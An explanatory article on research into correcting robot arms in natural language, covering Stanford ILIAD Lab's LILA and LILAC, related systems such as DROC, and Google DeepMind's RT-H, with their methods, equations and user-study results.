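# Correcting robots in natural language: LILAC, RT-H and related work from Stanford's ILIAD Lab

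## Background: shared control of a robot arm and the LILA system (to 2021)

In robotics, language correction means telling a robot in ordinary words to change what it is doing, for example to move further left or tilt the cup less. The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD Lab), led by the computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh, describes its work as developing algorithms for AI agents "that safely and reliably interact with people". Its research on correction spans three systems: LILA (2021), LILAC (2023) and RT-H (2024). RT-H was a Google DeepMind project whose first and last authors were also at Stanford.

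### Six directions of movement, two on the joystick

The research grew out of assistive robotics. Some people with limited use of their own arms have a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, which they steer with a joystick, a tube they sip and puff on, or a brain-computer interface. These devices all offer few degrees of freedom (DoF), which are the independent directions in which an arm or a joystick can move or turn. An ordinary joystick has two, while the arm's end effector (its working end, here a gripper) has six, because it can move along three axes and rotate about three.

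The usual solution is to control two axes at a time. In one mode, the stick moves the gripper forwards, backwards and sideways. Pressing a button changes the mode, so that the same stick raises and swivels the gripper, or tilts it. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) give the example of eating a bite of tofu, which takes four mode changes if nothing goes wrong. The diner lines up the fork above the tofu, changes mode to angle it for cutting, changes again to press down, changes back to straighten the fork, and changes once more to stab the piece.

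In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed daily users of the Kinova JACO, a commercial robot arm, and found that mode switching was a key problem because it took mental effort as well as time. Even able-bodied users spent about 17.4% of execution time switching modes. Mode switching was still a problem in 2025, when Tao, Yang and colleagues, in *LAMS*, used a large language model to choose the mode automatically.

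### Letting the robot do some of the work

One way out is to do without the joystick. A policy is a learned rule that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action. In imitation learning, engineers record demonstrations, which are examples of someone doing the task correctly, and train the policy to reproduce the actions in them. (A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a model of images and text that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions; Stanford ILIAD lists one, OpenVLA, among its papers of 2024.)

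Imitation learning needs many demonstrations because the policy learns only about the situations that appear in them. A slightly wrong action takes the arm off the demonstrated path, where the next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), who introduced LILAC in *No, to the Right*, wrote that fully autonomous methods need thousands to tens of thousands of demonstrations.

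Shared autonomy is a compromise in which the person's input and the robot's learned model together determine each movement. In a common version the robot simply mixes two actions, which Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, write as

$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r$

Here $a_h$ is the movement the person commands, $a_r$ is the movement the robot would add to help, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share. The help depends on the robot's guess about the person's goal. With three morsels on the plate and no evidence about which one the diner wants, $a_r$ moves the fork towards the middle of the three. As the joystick inputs make one morsel more probable, $a_r$ shifts towards it.

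This works well when there are only a few possible goals. It is less useful once the fork has reached the food, because cutting and scooping depend on how the arm moves rather than where it should go. To address this, the ILIAD Lab used a learned model to set which arm motions the joystick's two axes control.

### Learned latent actions

Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, observed that everyday tasks use only a small part of the motions an arm can make. Pouring water, for example, requires carrying the cup level and tipping it. Two numbers can describe these motions, even if the arm has seven joints.

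A person first guides the arm through the task by hand while a computer repeatedly records the arm's state $s$ (its joint angles) and its action $a$ (its joint speeds). These recordings train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and then rebuild it. The encoder takes $s$ and $a$ and outputs the two numbers, $z$, known as the latent action. The decoder takes $z$ and $s$ and outputs $\hat{a}$, an estimate of the original joint speeds. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error $\|a-\hat{a}\|^2$. Since the encoder passes only two numbers to the decoder, they have to capture the differences between actions that matter most in that state. In some versions, an extra penalty discourages abrupt changes, so that a slight push on the stick does not cause a large movement.

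After training, the encoder is no longer used. The joystick's two axes supply $z$, and the decoder converts them into joint speeds. The stick's control space is the set of arm movements it can produce at a given moment. This space changes as the arm moves, because the decoder also receives the state. For example, pushing the stick down might make the arm pour when the gripper holds a glass, but do something different when the gripper is empty.

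This dependence on the state is essential. In one simulation, a five-joint arm had to follow a wavy line while controlled by a single latent number. Autoencoders that ignored the state reconstructed the actions about as badly as principal component analysis, a standard linear compression method. Those that used the state reduced the error to 1–4% of that level.

Results with real users were mostly good. Ten people used latent actions to place a fork above a chosen morsel and succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. That beat several forms of shared autonomy, though the figures for those came from an earlier dataset with different participants. Eleven people then made a mock apple pie, using a decoder trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. They finished faster and used the joystick less than when they controlled the gripper directly, switching between moving and rotating it. But they did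 not clearly prefer the new method, and some said they enjoyed the greater freedom of direct control. Control with latent actions also became erratic away from the demonstrated movements, a problem that recurs throughout this research. One participant turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not get it back.

Most of these users were students or others at Stanford, so a later test with two disabled adults is more informative than its size suggests. The two had a combined five years' experience with assistive arms. Losey and colleagues report in their 2021 overview that both cut tofu and assembled a dessert more quickly and accurately with latent actions than with a conventional mapping.

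### Adding an instruction: LILA

This kind of decoder is given the arm's position but not the user's goal. Suppose the gripper is next to a jug of milk. The user might want to lift the jug, push it aside or pour from it, and demonstrations of all three pass through the same state. Because the decoder can return only one action for a given $s$ and $z$, $z$ has to specify the task as well as the movement. With only two numbers, it can do this for only a few tasks.

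*LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the difficulty with a toy problem, moving from the centre of a cross to any of its four tips with a one-axis controller. The controller never succeeded without further information, but adding either a second axis or an instruction in words solved the problem. On a real arm with a two-axis joystick, even an expert could make no progress without language, because the controls stopped making sense as soon as the gripper came near an object. Since a kitchen has dozens of tasks, it is easier to change the instruction than to keep adding axes to the joystick.

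LILA, short for Language-Informed Latent Actions, therefore gives the user's instruction $u$ to both networks. The decoder becomes a function of $s$, $u$ and $z$, and training is otherwise unchanged. The user gives the instruction once, at the start, and then steers the arm.

Getting a sentence into such a small network took some care. A pretrained language model first converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. The arm's state has only seven numbers. When Karamcheti and colleagues simply joined the two lists, the model failed to learn. They turned instead to feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which a separate small network converts the embedding into two sets of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. These rescale and shift the values $h$ inside the decoder, feature by feature:

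$h' = \gamma \odot h + \beta$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each value in $h$ has its own multiplier. The instruction thus changes how the decoder processes the state and the joystick input, without overwhelming them.

LILA replaces what the user typed or said with the training sentence whose embedding is closest. It has 15 training sentences for each of five tasks. When a participant asked for "yellow in purple", LILA retrieved "pick up the yellow banana and place it into the purple basket". The networks therefore receive only sentences they were trained on, which makes them more predictable, but anything the user adds is lost. Another participant told the arm to go to the left side of a bowl, then down, before taking the cereal bowl to the tray; the retrieved sentence mentioned only the cereal bowl and the tray. LILA would likewise replace a request for any other task with a sentence for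 one of the five.

In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) criticise LILA because this kind of lookup does not extend to new tasks or surroundings. They also object that a joystick requires the user's undivided attention. Karamcheti and colleagues concede that LILA cannot generalise to unseen tasks, but they regard the constant attention partly as an advantage, because a user who dislikes where the arm is going can stop steering.

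In the demonstrations for LILA, the researchers moved the arm towards an object, pulled it back and approached again, so that users could later reverse a movement with the stick. This back-and-forth made imitation learning slightly worse, presumably because it gives a policy opposite actions for the same state.

### The LILA study

Ten university students tried the system on a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm at a mock breakfast buffet. The five tasks were putting a banana in a basket, moving the basket to a tray, moving a cereal bowl to the tray, pouring a cup of marbles (standing in for milk) into the bowl, and pouring it into a coffee cup. Each student did two randomly chosen tasks with three methods. These were LILA, direct end-effector control with a button to switch between pairs of axes, and imitation learning, in which the student gave an instruction and the robot then acted on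 its own.

Users got significantly further through the tasks with LILA than with either alternative, and they controlled the arm more smoothly than with direct end-effector control. They also rated LILA higher on most survey questions. But success dropped steeply at the final stage of the tasks, and Karamcheti and colleagues identify fine movements such as pouring as the weak point.

LILA needed much less training data than imitation learning. It had 15 demonstrations per task. With the same number, the imitation policy could not reach for objects properly, so the researchers gave it 30, which took two more hours of work, and it still did poorly. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, LILA succeeded with 10 demonstrations each while imitation failed with 30. The researchers guessed that imitation would need 50 to 100. That is five to ten times as many as LILA used in the follow-up, though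 they describe it as almost two orders of magnitude more data.

Some of that gap is to be expected, because a person at the joystick corrected LILA's course the whole time, while nobody corrected the imitation policy. Karamcheti and colleagues also suspect that irregular timing in their control software made the imitation policy's errors worse. The study is good evidence that a little human steering can replace a lot of demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about how well imitation would do with more data and better engineering.

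Retrieval matched every instruction to the right task in four of the five cases. On "Pour Bowl", which involves pouring the marbles into the cereal bowl, it matched only 67% of instructions correctly. That figure is based on few sentences, since each student attempted just two tasks, so a couple of errors would change it substantially. Errors still matter, because a wrong match gives the user a joystick set up for the wrong task.

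### "A little to the right"

When the arm strayed slightly from the path they wanted, many of the students talked to it unprompted, saying "a little to the right" or "no, grasp it by the handle!" LILA could not use these remarks because its instruction stayed fixed for the whole task. Even if someone had typed them in, retrieval would have replaced them with one of the 75 training sentences, all of which described complete tasks.

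The students were offering online corrections, which a person gives and the robot acts on while the task is under way. An online correction can also be an intervention, in which a person overrides a robot that is otherwise acting by itself. But LILA's users were already steering, so they needed the joystick to respond differently.

In *Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators*, Broad, Arkin and colleagues (2017) had already presented a system for correcting a robot online in words. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the system translated a phrase into one of a set of corrections that the designers had specified by hand. A motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm, then found movements to satisfy that correction. The method needed little data, but it required a full model of how the surroundings behave and could handle only the corrections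 that the designers had foreseen.

The alternative is to correct the robot after the attempt, which is of little help if it has already spilled the marbles. Cui and colleagues put the method of Sharma and colleagues in this group. It too relies on a planner, which searches for the movement with the lowest cost, a score for how undesirable each position or speed is. A neural network converts a sentence and a camera image into a map of additional costs, and the planner tries again with those included. In simulation, the original planner failed on 6.4% of problems. One correction fixed 81% of those failures, and a second raised the total to 93%.

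The label "after the attempt" is debatable, since Sharma and colleagues say users can give a correction at any time during execution. Their method still depends on a planner, which LILA did not need. The lab's next system, LILAC, kept LILA's joystick and let users change what the joystick did mid-task by giving a correction.

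## LILAC: corrections in words that change what the joystick does (2022–2023)

In LILAC (Language-Informed Latent Actions with Corrections), as in LILA, the user gives an instruction and then steers the arm with a two-axis joystick. LILAC also lets the user speak again at any time, and each new sentence changes the joystick's control space. Cui and colleagues give the example of putting a book on a shelf. Small errors add up while the user carries the book, and it reaches the shelf at the wrong angle. A LILA user would be stuck at this point, because the joystick doesn't give enough control over the angle. With LILAC the user can say "tilt down a little bit", after which pushing the stick left tilts the gripper.

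### Two directions at a time

LILAC calculates the arm's next movement as

$\hat{a} = Bz$

Here $z$ is the pair of numbers from the joystick. The result, $\hat{a}$, is six numbers, three for the change in the gripper's position and three for the change in its rotation. $B$ is a six-by-two matrix, and each joystick axis moves the gripper in the direction given by one of its columns. Neural networks compute a new $B$ at every time step from the current state and the user's words.

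LILA passed $z$ through a neural network along with the other inputs, but LILAC's networks only choose $B$, which makes it easier to work out what the joystick can do. If the columns of $B$ are $b_1$ and $b_2$, the movement is always $z_1 b_1 + z_2 b_2$, so at any moment the user can reach only a two-dimensional slice of the six-dimensional space of movements.

An invented example with three axes instead of six shows how someone gets stuck. Write each movement as (forward, up, tilt), and suppose that near the shelf the two columns are

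$b_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad b_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$

Pushing the first axis halfway, $z = (0.5, 0)$, moves the gripper by $(0.4, 0.3, 0)$, which is forward and up. The user can combine the two axes to move it forward, back, up or down in any proportion. But the third number is always $0 \cdot z_1 + 0 \cdot z_2 = 0$, so no joystick input can tilt the book. When the user says "tilt down", the first column becomes $(0, 0, -1)$. The same half push, $z = (0.5, 0)$, now gives $(0, 0, -0.5)$, which only tilts the book down.

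LILAC's training method helps explain why the direction a user needs might be missing. Like LILA, LILAC learns by compressing and rebuilding the demonstrated actions, but it uses $B$ to rebuild them. The columns of $B$ therefore tend towards the directions in which the demonstrators moved in similar states. A demonstrator who reached the shelf with the book already at the right angle did not need to tilt it there, so the columns might not include tilting.

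The formula also gives $\hat{a} = 0$ when $z = 0$, whatever $B$ is. When the user lets go of the stick, the model outputs no movement, so the arm cannot continue the task by itself.

As its last step before using $B$, LILAC makes the columns perpendicular and gives each a length of one, as in the invented example. This stops the two joystick axes from doing nearly the same thing. Because the columns always have the same length, "tilt down" and "tilt down a little bit" cannot differ in strength. The user's words set only the direction, and the user controls how far to move with the joystick. The user can even tilt the gripper up after saying "tilt down" by pushing the stick the other way.

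### The stack of corrections

LILAC keeps the original instruction and the user's corrections in a stack, and the one on top sets the joystick's control space. Each new correction goes on top (a "push"). When the user has finished with it, they press a button to remove it (a "pop"), and the joystick returns to the control space for the previous correction or, if none remain, the original instruction.

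The networks receive only the most recent sentence on the pile, so a correction temporarily replaces the instruction. While "tilt down" is on top, they receive nothing about books or shelves. Removing a correction does not undo the movement the user made with it. In the book example, the gripper stays tilted, as the user wants.

As in LILA, the networks receive the closest training sentence rather than the user's exact words. The training sentences now include two kinds of corrections. Directional corrections, such as "to the right" or "rotate counterclockwise", describe a movement. Referential corrections, such as "towards the blue marker", mention something in the scene.

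### A gate for the state

A referential correction is no use to the model unless it has the marker's position. "To the left" needs no such information, since left is the same direction wherever the marker is. LILAC takes advantage of this with a gate, a number $\alpha$ that controls whether information about the state gets through:

$h_{\text{gated}} = \alpha\, h_{\text{state}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{bias}}$

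The list $h_{\text{state}}$ holds 128 numbers that a small network computes from the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position and rotation, and the position of every object in the scene. The list $h_{\text{bias}}$ is the same length, but its values are set in training and do not vary with the state. FiLM then adjusts $h_{\text{gated}}$ based on the sentence, as in LILA, and a final network turns the result into $B$.

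With $\alpha = 1$, the state passes through unchanged. With $\alpha = 0$, $h_{\text{gated}}$ equals $h_{\text{bias}}$, and $B$ depends only on the words. Suppose a researcher demonstrates "to the left" once, with the arm above a waste-paper bin. With $\alpha = 0$, the networks receive the same input above the bin and above the bookshelf, so they must produce the same $B$, and one example is enough for every state. If the networks also received the state, they couldn't learn from that one example that the bin was irrelevant. "To the left" might then produce a different movement above the bookshelf, and the researcher would have to repeat the correction in many places.

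GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, sets the gate based on the sentence. Cui and colleagues gave it a description of the task and some examples, and spent no more than ten minutes refining this prompt, which they checked on five other sentences. They decided against counting the objects a sentence mentions because that rule gets some sentences wrong. "No, the blue!" names no object, yet following it requires locating something blue, while "move the robot left" names one but requires no information about the scene.

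Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues described an early version of LILAC in *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections*. It also had a middle setting of 0.5 for sentences that seemed partly instruction and partly correction. They found that GPT-3 worked "incredibly well out of the box", but gave no figure for its accuracy. A mistake would matter because a gate set to 0 for "no, the blue!" would remove the positions that the model needs.

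The gate and the joystick together keep LILAC small. It has 188,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a laptop can train it without a graphics processor. LILAC does not need a model of how the surroundings behave, which older planning methods required, but something still has to supply the coordinates of every object. Cui and colleagues' claim that it does not need full knowledge of the state therefore needs some qualification.

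### The pilot: direct control did about as well

The researchers tested the early version in a pilot study with five people in 2022. They reused LILA's breakfast-buffet demonstrations and added one correction for each of six directions, plus "lower the bowl" and "tilt the cup". One person collected all the data in two hours.

An expert first tried two tasks, putting a basket on a tray and pouring from a cup into a mug. The expert completed both with LILAC and with direct end-effector control. LILA failed on both because the expert could not recover after overshooting. An imitation policy that accepted corrections also failed, because it had too little data.

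Each of the five participants then did one randomly assigned task with LILAC, LILA and direct control. They spoke their corrections, and a researcher typed them in. LILAC did better than LILA on every measure. Its success rate was only slightly higher than that of direct control, a difference that means very little with one task per person, and participants' ratings of the two were mixed.

Karamcheti and colleagues suggest several reasons why direct control did so well. Three of the five participants had operated a robot remotely before. Everyone had three minutes to practise each method, longer than in earlier studies, and people got used to direct control faster than to LILAC. The tasks were also fairly simple and mostly didn't require moving and rotating the gripper at the same time. The researchers expected direct control to do worse at sweeping, wiping or feeding someone, which involve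 contact and at least three degrees of freedom.

LILAC did have one clear advantage. Direct control required many more abrupt joystick movements, which the researchers consider more tiring and potentially unsafe. Still, they acknowledge direct control can be "similarly effective in some cases". A larger study with harder tasks could have settled whether LILAC is better than direct control, the simple method it was meant to replace.

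### The 2023 study

The next study was larger and used harder tasks, but it dropped the comparison with direct control. Cui and colleagues recruited 12 university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, and compared LILAC with LILA and an imitation policy.

The five tasks took place at a desk:

- throwing a crumpled piece of paper into a bin
- moving a marker from a shelf to a metal tin
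- opening a drawer by its small knob
- inserting a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare on either side
- watering a plant from a cup, with marbles as the water

Each student did three of the five tasks with all three methods, making two attempts at each. The order of the methods varied between students.

The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of complete tasks, an average of ten per task. They then spent less than two hours recording corrections by replaying the demonstrations, stopping at random points and guiding the arm by hand through a correction. This gave the model examples of corrections that start in the middle of a task, where users would need them.

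To measure partial progress, the researchers divided each task into reaching the object, grasping it, moving it to its destination and completing the task. LILAC had the highest success rate at all four stages, and its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant at every stage except reaching. This fits the book example, since getting close to an object needs the least precision. The students also significantly preferred LILAC on six of the seven survey questions, including ease of use and willingness to use it again.

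In individual attempts, the corrections helped with grasping and alignment. In the drawer task, the imitation policy never reached the knob. LILA and LILAC both brought the gripper to it, but both users then had trouble lining up the grasp. The LILA user could not recover, whereas the LILAC user gave a correction and opened the drawer. In the plant-watering task, the imitation policy knocked over the cup. A LILAC user needed two corrections in quick succession, one to grasp the cup and another to line it up for pouring.

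Learned latent actions work less well away from the demonstrated movements, and corrections may also have reduced this problem. In the drawer task, the gripper's paths stayed closer to the training demonstrations with LILAC than with LILA. A small early correction can keep the arm where the learned control space still produces sensible movements.

The comparison with imitation is not very informative, because the imitation policy had only about ten demonstrations per task, far fewer than the LILA researchers thought it would need. The comparison with LILA is more useful, because both systems learned from the same data and users steered both throughout. But the LILA in this study was LILAC's network without the gate, and its users could not give corrections, so the results do not show how much the gate alone contributed.

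Some participants soon stopped using the control space LILAC produced for their instruction and did most of the task in correction mode, moving along one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues write that this turned LILAC into "a glorified end-effector control". For these participants, LILAC's advantage over LILA may have come largely from regaining the ordinary axes of movement, which direct control provides without any learning. Saying "tilt down" may be easier than pressing a button until the right mode comes up, but the study cannot show this because it did not include direct control as a comparison.

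It is also unclear whether LILAC would outperform direct control on the tasks where the researchers who ran the pilot expected direct control to struggle. Cui and colleagues say that simple corrections may not be enough when a task requires three or more degrees of freedom at once, and that relying on corrections could make long tasks, such as making a cup of tea, frustratingly slow. They suggest improving the control spaces for the original instructions, so that users need fewer corrections.

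### Corrections that depend on context

LILAC cannot interpret corrections that depend on what came before, such as "undo that" or "no, the other way", because the networks receive each sentence on its own. "Tilt" and "rotate" were ambiguous because some users meant them from their own point of view and others from the robot's. When the gate removes the state, it also removes the gripper's current orientation, so the model has to give "tilt down" the same meaning everywhere. LILAC also does not learn from corrections during use, so someone who has the same trouble with the drawer later will have to repeat the correction.

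In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) tackled these problems with DROC, a system that has no joystick. GPT-4 divides an instruction into steps and writes a short program for each one. The robot then acts by itself, so every correction is an intervention.

Suppose a person tells the robot to put the scissors in the top drawer. The robot goes to pick up the scissors while the drawer is still closed, and the person interrupts, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a problem with the plan and writes a new plan. The robot then misses the drawer handle, and the person says "move a little bit to the right", followed by "a bit more". These corrections concern a single movement, so GPT-4 rewrites the program for that step.

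"A bit more" makes no sense without the previous correction. GPT-4 could be given the whole interaction history, but irrelevant details would make that correction harder to find. DROC therefore first shows GPT-4 the correction alone and asks whether it depends on the last interaction, the initial one or neither. "Keep going" depends on the last interaction, "now you can continue" on the initial one, and "move right a little bit" on neither. LILAC's gate relies on a similar observation, that the wording of a correction often shows what other information is needed to interpret it.

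GPT-4 also decides whether to interpret a direction in an object's frame of reference or a fixed one. Zha and colleagues noticed that people tend to give directions relative to the object they are dealing with. While the robot is opening a drawer, for example, "move forward a bit" means towards the drawer. GPT-4 also scales vague distances such as "a little bit" to the size of the object. Choosing the frame only partly solves LILAC's difficulty, which came from the difference between the user's viewpoint and the robot's. A person facing the robot could still say "right" and mean the robot's left.

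DROC mainly adds a memory. After each step or plan, GPT-4 summarises what might be useful again, such as how to grip a handle, how far to pull a drawer or the fact that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. For a new task, DROC looks for stored knowledge from tasks with similar descriptions, then compares images of the objects. The images matter because a grip that works on a round knob may not work on a horizontal handle, even if both instructions are to open a drawer.

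In tests on individual movements, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, an earlier method that treats each correction as a new instruction and has no memory. After two rounds it needed few or none. Zha and colleagues also tested whether corrections to one plan would help with a related task. They compared DROC with a version that reused saved plans without extracting any general lesson from them. The average numbers of corrections on the new tasks were:

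| What the robot had to remember | DROC | Reusing saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot or task allows | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common-sense rules | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

DROC did better in every row, but the researchers devised the tasks themselves and ran each one only three times. In the tests on individual movements, three of the paper's authors gave the corrections. They knew how DROC worked and what kinds of sentence it could handle, so they probably needed fewer corrections than a newcomer would. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a more recent system and an experiment in which study participants correct a robot that is standing a cup upright on a table. The researchers then check whether the saved corrections help it to stand a box upright on a shelf. The participants give these corrections after seeing a step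 fail, though, rather than while the robot is moving.

There is some evidence that expertise affects how well words alone work. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines words with a physical correction, such as a turn of a steering wheel, and gives the physical correction more weight when the words are vague. When 12 experts corrected a robot arm, words alone worked about as well as the combination. But when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car, the combination had an error of 0.46, against 0.57 for words alone and 0.58 for physical corrections alone. The tasks also differed, but Abi Nader and colleagues point to the non-experts' indirect phrasing, such as "move to the right lane", which matched none of the features the system could adjust.

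QuickLAP's designers have to choose those features in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system in which a correction can add, broaden or remove a feature. The system handles only part of a request such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", because it does not use "even further" to change how much the distance matters.

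## RT-H: correcting the robot's description of its next movement (2024)

LILAC's arm moves only while the user is pushing the joystick. RT-H (Robot Transformer with Action Hierarchies) has no joystick. The robot does the task by itself, and a person intervenes only when it is failing or about to fail. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained the policy at Google DeepMind to produce a language motion before each action. A language motion is a short phrase for the next movement, such as "move arm forward" or "close gripper", and a person corrects the robot by replacing it with another phrase.

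### From task to phrase to action

RT-H is a modified version of RT-2, an earlier VLA from Google DeepMind. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built RT-2 by taking a model that answers questions about images and training it to output robot actions as strings of whole numbers. Most of these numbers each stand for one component of the movement, such as how far the gripper rises, on a scale with 256 steps.

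RT-2 predicts these numbers directly from the camera image and the instruction. Similar wording helps it connect similar tasks, such as "pick coke can" and "pick an apple". But "pick coke can" and "pour a cup" are worded differently, even though the arm moves in much the same way until it grasps the object. Language motions make this overlap explicit, because both tasks begin with phrases like "move arm forward".

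A policy that first predicts a coarse description of the movement and then the exact action is called an action hierarchy. Belkhale and colleagues write theirs as

$\pi(a, z \mid o, g) = \pi_h(z \mid o, g)\,\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z)$

Here $o$ is the observation (the camera image), $g$ is the task in words, $z$ is the language motion and $a$ is the action. The left side is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to a language motion and an action together. The high-level policy $\pi_h$ chooses the language motion based on the image and the task. The low-level policy $\pi_l$ then chooses the action based on the image, the task and the language motion.

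A correction overrides $\pi_h$. Suppose $\pi_h$ gives "move arm forward" a probability of 0.8 and "move arm up" a probability of 0.1. If the person types "move arm up", that phrase, $z^*$, replaces $z$ regardless of these probabilities, and the action comes from $\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z^*)$. Because $\pi_l$ still receives the task $g$, RT-H can move the arm up in a way that suits opening a jar. In LILAC, a correction temporarily replaces the instruction.

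RT-H uses one model with 55 billion parameters to predict both the language motion and the action, and the prompt determines which. The language motion query is a question about what skill the robot should use for the task. The action query is a question about what action it should take, and includes "with current skill" followed by the language motion. Half of the training examples came from the general image-and-text data used for RT-2, and the rest were split equally between the two queries. Sharing one model lets both steps draw on what it learned from the web.

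Running the two queries one after the other would double the wait for each action, and Brohan and colleagues report that the largest RT-2 produces only one to three actions per second. Belkhale and colleagues therefore trained the language motion query to predict one step ahead, so the model can predict the next step's phrase while it computes the current action from the phrase it predicted at the previous step. Running the queries together takes hardly any longer than running RT-2.

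### Labelling the demonstrations

To train RT-H, the researchers needed a language motion for every time step in 100,000 demonstrations. They found that human labellers used inconsistent wording, marked transitions between movements at the wrong time, and misjudged directions because of the camera angle.

The researchers wrote a program to label the robot's movements, using the robot's own record of how it moved. The program checks nine numbers at each step: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation, two for the movement of the robot's base and one for opening or closing the gripper. It ignores any below a threshold and puts the rest into words, largest first. If the arm is moving forward, rising very slightly and starting to close its gripper, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". There were more than 2,500 possible language motions, but only about 256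 were in regular use.

Each phrase covers a range of movements. In the demonstrations labelled "move arm forward", the arm moved at different speeds and also turned by varying amounts. RT-H predicts the exact movement from the phrase, the image and the task. For example, "move arm left" brought an oatmeal packet directly above the bowl it was going into, and in a jar-closing task it brought the lid into position on the jar. The researchers had tried writing a fixed movement for each phrase, but for many phrases no single movement was both safe and effective.

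More detailed phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly", would give $\pi_l$ more information about the action but would be harder for $\pi_h$ to predict. If a phrase fully specified the action, $\pi_h$ would have to solve the same problem as RT-2, while a phrase that only restated the task would not help $\pi_l$. Phrases that mention objects, such as "grasp the object handle", might be more natural for people to use, but a program cannot derive them from arm movements alone.

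Belkhale and colleagues measured both steps on demonstrations they had kept out of training. For the more varied tasks, the mean squared error of the predicted actions was 27.7 with RT-2 and 23.6 with RT-H. It fell to 17.8 when they gave the action query the correct label instead of RT-H's predicted phrase. Better phrase prediction should therefore improve the actions, but 17.8 is an optimistic target. The program derives the correct label from the same action the model has to predict, so the label already contains information about that action.

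### A correction, from keypress to resumed autonomy

One of the videos on the project page for *RT-H* shows the robot trying to open a jar of pistachios with its arm too low to grasp the lid. An operator can correct this as follows:

1. The operator watches the robot, and a screen can show the current language motion. On seeing that the arm is too low, the operator presses a key to enter correction mode.
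2. The operator types "move arm up" or presses a shortcut key for it. This phrase goes into the action query in place of RT-H's own prediction, and the arm rises.
3. At regular intervals, the system asks the operator whether to keep the phrase, change it or leave correction mode.
4. Once the arm is high enough, the operator leaves correction mode. RT-H goes back to predicting its own language motions and continues with the jar.

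An RT-H operator controls the direction of a movement but has little control over its distance, because they can only choose when to change the phrase. A LILAC user decides how far to move by pushing the stick. If the RT-H operator says "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, they have to give another phrase to bring it back. Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that this can be frustrating and slower than operating the arm remotely. They say it rarely happens on tasks like those in the training data but becomes more likely the more a task differs from them.

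### Performance without corrections

The 100,000 demonstrations included 70,000 of six fairly simple types of kitchen task and 30,000 covering 24 more varied types. For the main test, the researchers chose eight of the hardest tasks:

- turning a bowl upright
- opening a pistachio jar
- closing the jar
- moving a bowl away from a cereal dispenser
- putting a bowl under the dispenser
- placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl
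- taking a scoop from a basket
- pulling a napkin from a dispenser

Each policy attempted each of the eight tasks ten times. RT-2 succeeded in 25% of its trials and RT-H in 40%. RT-H did better than RT-2 on six tasks. RT-2 failed every attempt at four tasks, and RT-H at two.

These percentages correspond to about 20 and 32 successes, so chance could have affected them considerably. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 17–35% for RT-2 and 30–51% for RT-H. Other tests also favoured RT-H, which makes its advantage more believable. With policies trained only on the simpler kitchen tasks, RT-H succeeded 65% of the time on unfamiliar objects, compared with 55% for RT-2, and did better in a new building with different lighting and floors.

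Belkhale and colleagues then tested whether the words helped, or whether any intermediate step would do. When they replaced each language motion with an arbitrary number, performance dropped sharply, even though the numbers distinguished the same motions. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so learning about one can help the model with the other, but this similarity is lost when the phrases are replaced with arbitrary numbers.

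Another variant used cluster numbers instead of phrases. An algorithm sorted the recorded actions into 256 clusters of similar movements, and the model predicted a cluster number before each action. This variant did only slightly worse than RT-H on average, and it was better at opening and closing the jar. The researchers suggest that the clusters described precise movements in more detail but were harder to predict across a broad range of tasks.

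The cluster result weakens the case that words are essential for good performance, because numbers can work nearly as well as phrases if each one stands for a group of similar actions. The arbitrary numbers may have done badly partly because there were so many of them, most of which rarely appeared in training. Words are still better for corrections, since an operator who wants the arm to rise can say "move arm up" but wouldn't know which cluster number to enter.

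### Learning from corrections

RT-H succeeded almost every time when a person corrected its language motions during the task. This suggests that the action query could usually produce the right movement when given the right phrase. The researchers therefore used the corrections to improve RT-H's phrase prediction, so that it would need less help.

The researchers collected 30 successful episodes with corrections for each of the eight tasks. They trained only the language motion query on the images and the operator's phrases from these episodes. They also kept training both queries on the original data so that the model would not lose what it had learned. There were about 300 times as many demonstration samples as correction samples, but the corrections made up 4% of the training mixture, compared with 23% for the language motion query on the demonstrations. Each correction sample therefore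 appeared about $300 \times 4/23 \approx 52$ times as often as a demonstration sample.

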